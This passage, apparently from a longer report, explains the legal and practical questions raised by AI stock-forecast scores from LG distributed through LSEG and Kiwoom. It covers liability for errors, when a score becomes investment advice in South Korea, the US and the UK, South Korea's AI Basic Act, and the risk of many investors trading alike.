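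Customers can also misunderstand quality figures. In August, Toss reported an accuracy of 0.756 for a system that judges whether a piece of information helps explain a price move, but 손 points out that this does not mean 75.6 percent of what customers read is correct. Toss also reported a precision of 0.548, which means that about 45 percent of the items the system accepted as evidence were unsuitable. Thinkpool says its technology came first among seven systems in a test with 15 questions and 45 human judges, but the test did not cover Kiwoom's complete chatbot.

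### Who answers for a mistake?

Many high-scoring stocks failed to rise even in LG's own tests, so a wrong forecast is not necessarily anyone's fault. A customer has a stronger complaint if someone involved made an avoidable error.

In the earlier share-split example, the system treated the halved price as a crash and gave the stock a 15. Suppose Kiwoom shows that score to its customers, and one of them sells and misses a later gain. The error began with LSEG if it supplied prices that weren't adjusted for the split, or with LG if the data were correct and the model processed them incorrectly. Kiwoom could have withheld scores for companies with recent splits, and the customer could have checked the news. But the customer would normally have a contract only with Kiwoom and no access to the data behind the score.

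LSEG says in its fact sheet that it is not liable for errors or delays, or "for any actions taken in reliance on such content", although it promises "confident decision making" in the same document. Data suppliers commonly use such disclaimers, and the signed contracts may contain different terms. The contracts among LG, LSEG and Kiwoom are not public, so it is unclear whether Kiwoom could recover any compensation it paid to customers.

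A supplier's disclaimer also does not remove a broker's legal duties to its customers. LG says people make the final investment decision, which is reasonable if they have enough information to disagree with the score. A fund with its own analysts can do this much more easily than a beginner can. *170만명이 선택한 키움증권 MTS…비결은 'AI 투자도우미'* (이, 2026) reports that beginners account for much of the growth in the simple mode of Kiwoom's app, which 1.7 million people have used.

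Responsibility will be harder to assign if brokers combine forecasts with automatic trading. *AI 주식주문 '정상처리'돼도 고객 뜻과 다르면…누가 책임질까* (손, 2026) describes a customer who tells an AI to buy 10 shares, but the AI orders 100. The broker's system processes the order normally, so its records show no error. Song Min-kyu, vice-president of the Korea Institute of Finance, wants the industry to clarify who is responsible for such accidents and to prevent unsuitable recommendations, according to 전자신문's *[22회 스마트금융컨퍼런스] 송민규 한국금융연구원 부원장 “금융 AI, 소비자 신뢰 확보해야* (2026).

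Non-binding guidance from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, offers some help. The FSB published a draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), in June. The final version, from October, contains 12 recommended practices, according to *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026). The guidance distinguishes between recording an AI system's inputs and results and explaining how the system reached those results. In the share-split example, the records would show which price the model received, and the explanation would show whether the false crash lowered the score. An investigator would need both to trace the mistake.

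### When does a score become investment advice?

A broker's duties depend partly on whether it has given a customer information or advice. In South Korea, the United States and the United Kingdom, a score is more likely to count as advice if the broker tailors it to a particular customer or tells them what to do.

South Korea's Financial Investment Services and Capital Markets Act regulates the business of advising people on the value of securities or on whether to trade them. It exempts publications, broadcasts and similar messages to the general public, but a company that charges for such impersonal advice must still notify the authorities. Since August 2024, the company has also needed full registration as an adviser if it exchanges messages with customers, a rule aimed at paid chat rooms for stock tips. By the same logic, a page that shows everyone Palantir's score is easier to defend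 as general information than a chatbot that answers "Should I sell my Palantir shares?" Kiwoom is a licensed broker, but if it recommends a stock to an ordinary customer, the Financial Consumer Protection Act requires it to consider whether the stock suits that person.

The US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an adviser to include anyone whose regular business is to issue "analyses or reports concerning securities" for pay. The scores and commentary fit that description, but the Act excludes genuine financial publications of general and regular circulation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to newsletters that gave all readers the same impersonal advice. LSEG could reasonably claim the exclusion for a standard daily file of scores, though no court appears to have ruled on a file like this.

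A US broker that showed the scores to private customers would also have to consider Regulation Best Interest, which applies when a broker recommends a security. To decide whether a message is a recommendation, the Securities and Exchange Commission considers whether a customer could reasonably see it as a call to action and how closely the broker has tailored it to them. A score of 92 in a table of all stocks might be information, but a message to selected customers saying "New score of 92: buy today" would probably be a recommendation. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, says its existing rules on supervision and customer communications also apply when firms use generative AI.

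Under the UK's Regulated Activities Order, most authorised firms give regulated investment advice only when they make a personal recommendation, which is one presented as suitable for the customer or based on the customer's circumstances. For unauthorised companies, the definition is wider and covers advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular share, with exceptions for some publications. Since April 2026, authorised firms with the right permission have also been able to offer "targeted support", which means suggestions designed for groups of customers in similar situations.

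Publicity can affect how customers understand a score. In April, Jo described the Kiwoom service as explaining "not only what to buy, but why". In September, ZDNet Korea's report on LG's event presented the company's financial AI as support for analysing information rather than for investment judgement. The September description fits general information much better. If Kiwoom advertised the service with Jo's description, it would be harder to argue that a score of 92 was not a recommendation.

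### What does South Korea's AI Basic Act require?

The Act applies whether or not a score counts as advice. It took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Its strictest relevant rules cover high-impact AI, which the law firm Cooley (2026) describes as AI that significantly affects human life, safety or fundamental rights. In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, the listed uses include student assessment, and the government can add others by decree. Loan screening also counts as high-impact, according to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim.

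Stock forecasts are not on the Act's list. Unlike a loan decision, which determines whether a particular person can borrow, a forecast score is information that readers can choose whether to act on. The scores are therefore probably not high-impact AI, unless the government decides otherwise.

The transparency rules for generative AI almost certainly apply, because a language model writes the commentary. Providers must tell customers in advance that a service uses generative AI, and must label the AI's output. Shin & Kim say the Act distinguishes between AI developers and companies that build services on their AI, and places no duties on people who only use those services. In the Kiwoom service, LG would be the developer, Kiwoom would offer the service, and investors would be the users. *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act*, a 2026 law review article, discusses errors in the Act's transparency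 provisions that the science ministry had to work around.

A label saying that AI wrote the commentary would not show whether the commentary gave the real reasons for a score. The Act requires providers of high-impact AI to plan how they will explain a system's results and main criteria, as far as technically possible. If the scores are not high-impact, LG can use the explanations to sell the service without having to meet that requirement.

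### Could many customers trade alike?

Regulators worry that investors who use similar AI models will buy and sell the same assets at the same time and make price swings larger. The FSB's 2024 report *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* includes this risk. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) reports that more recent warnings from the FSB, FINRA and Canada's banking regulator have emphasised high share valuations, borrowing by private investors and cyberattacks. Borrowing would make similar trading more dangerous because investors who buy with borrowed money may have to sell when prices fall.

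The forecast scores are unlikely to threaten the whole US market, where hundreds of billions of dollars of shares change hands every day. If 100 funds each split $10 million equally among the same 20 high-scoring stocks, they would put $50 million into each stock. That is 5 percent of a day's trading in a large company whose shares trade $1 billion a day, but 25 days' trading in a small company whose shares trade $2 million a day. The funds could not all buy the small company's shares without pushing the price up sharply.

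Private investors could have a similar effect on small companies. If 1 percent of the 1.7 million people who have used Kiwoom's simple mode each put $500 into the same stock, they would spend $8.5 million. That is less than 1 percent of a day's trading in the large company but more than four days' trading in the small one. New scores would reach Seoul in the early evening, so many of these orders could arrive together when the US market opened. If the score later fell, these investors might all try to sell at once. Kiwoom could reduce this risk by leaving out companies whose shares trade very little, although the forecasts may be most useful for those companies.

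An error in LG's system, such as a missed share split, could also give every fund and broker that used the file the same wrong score. Large funds might notice that it contradicted their other signals, but private investors who had only the score would be more likely to act on it.

The pension fund could have a larger effect on prices than thousands of private investors. If an AI forecast led it to move 1 percent of its assets between won and dollars, it would trade about $10 billion, enough to affect the exchange rate if it acted quickly. But the September agreement is for forecasting and analysis, and neither LG nor the fund has announced that the system will trade.
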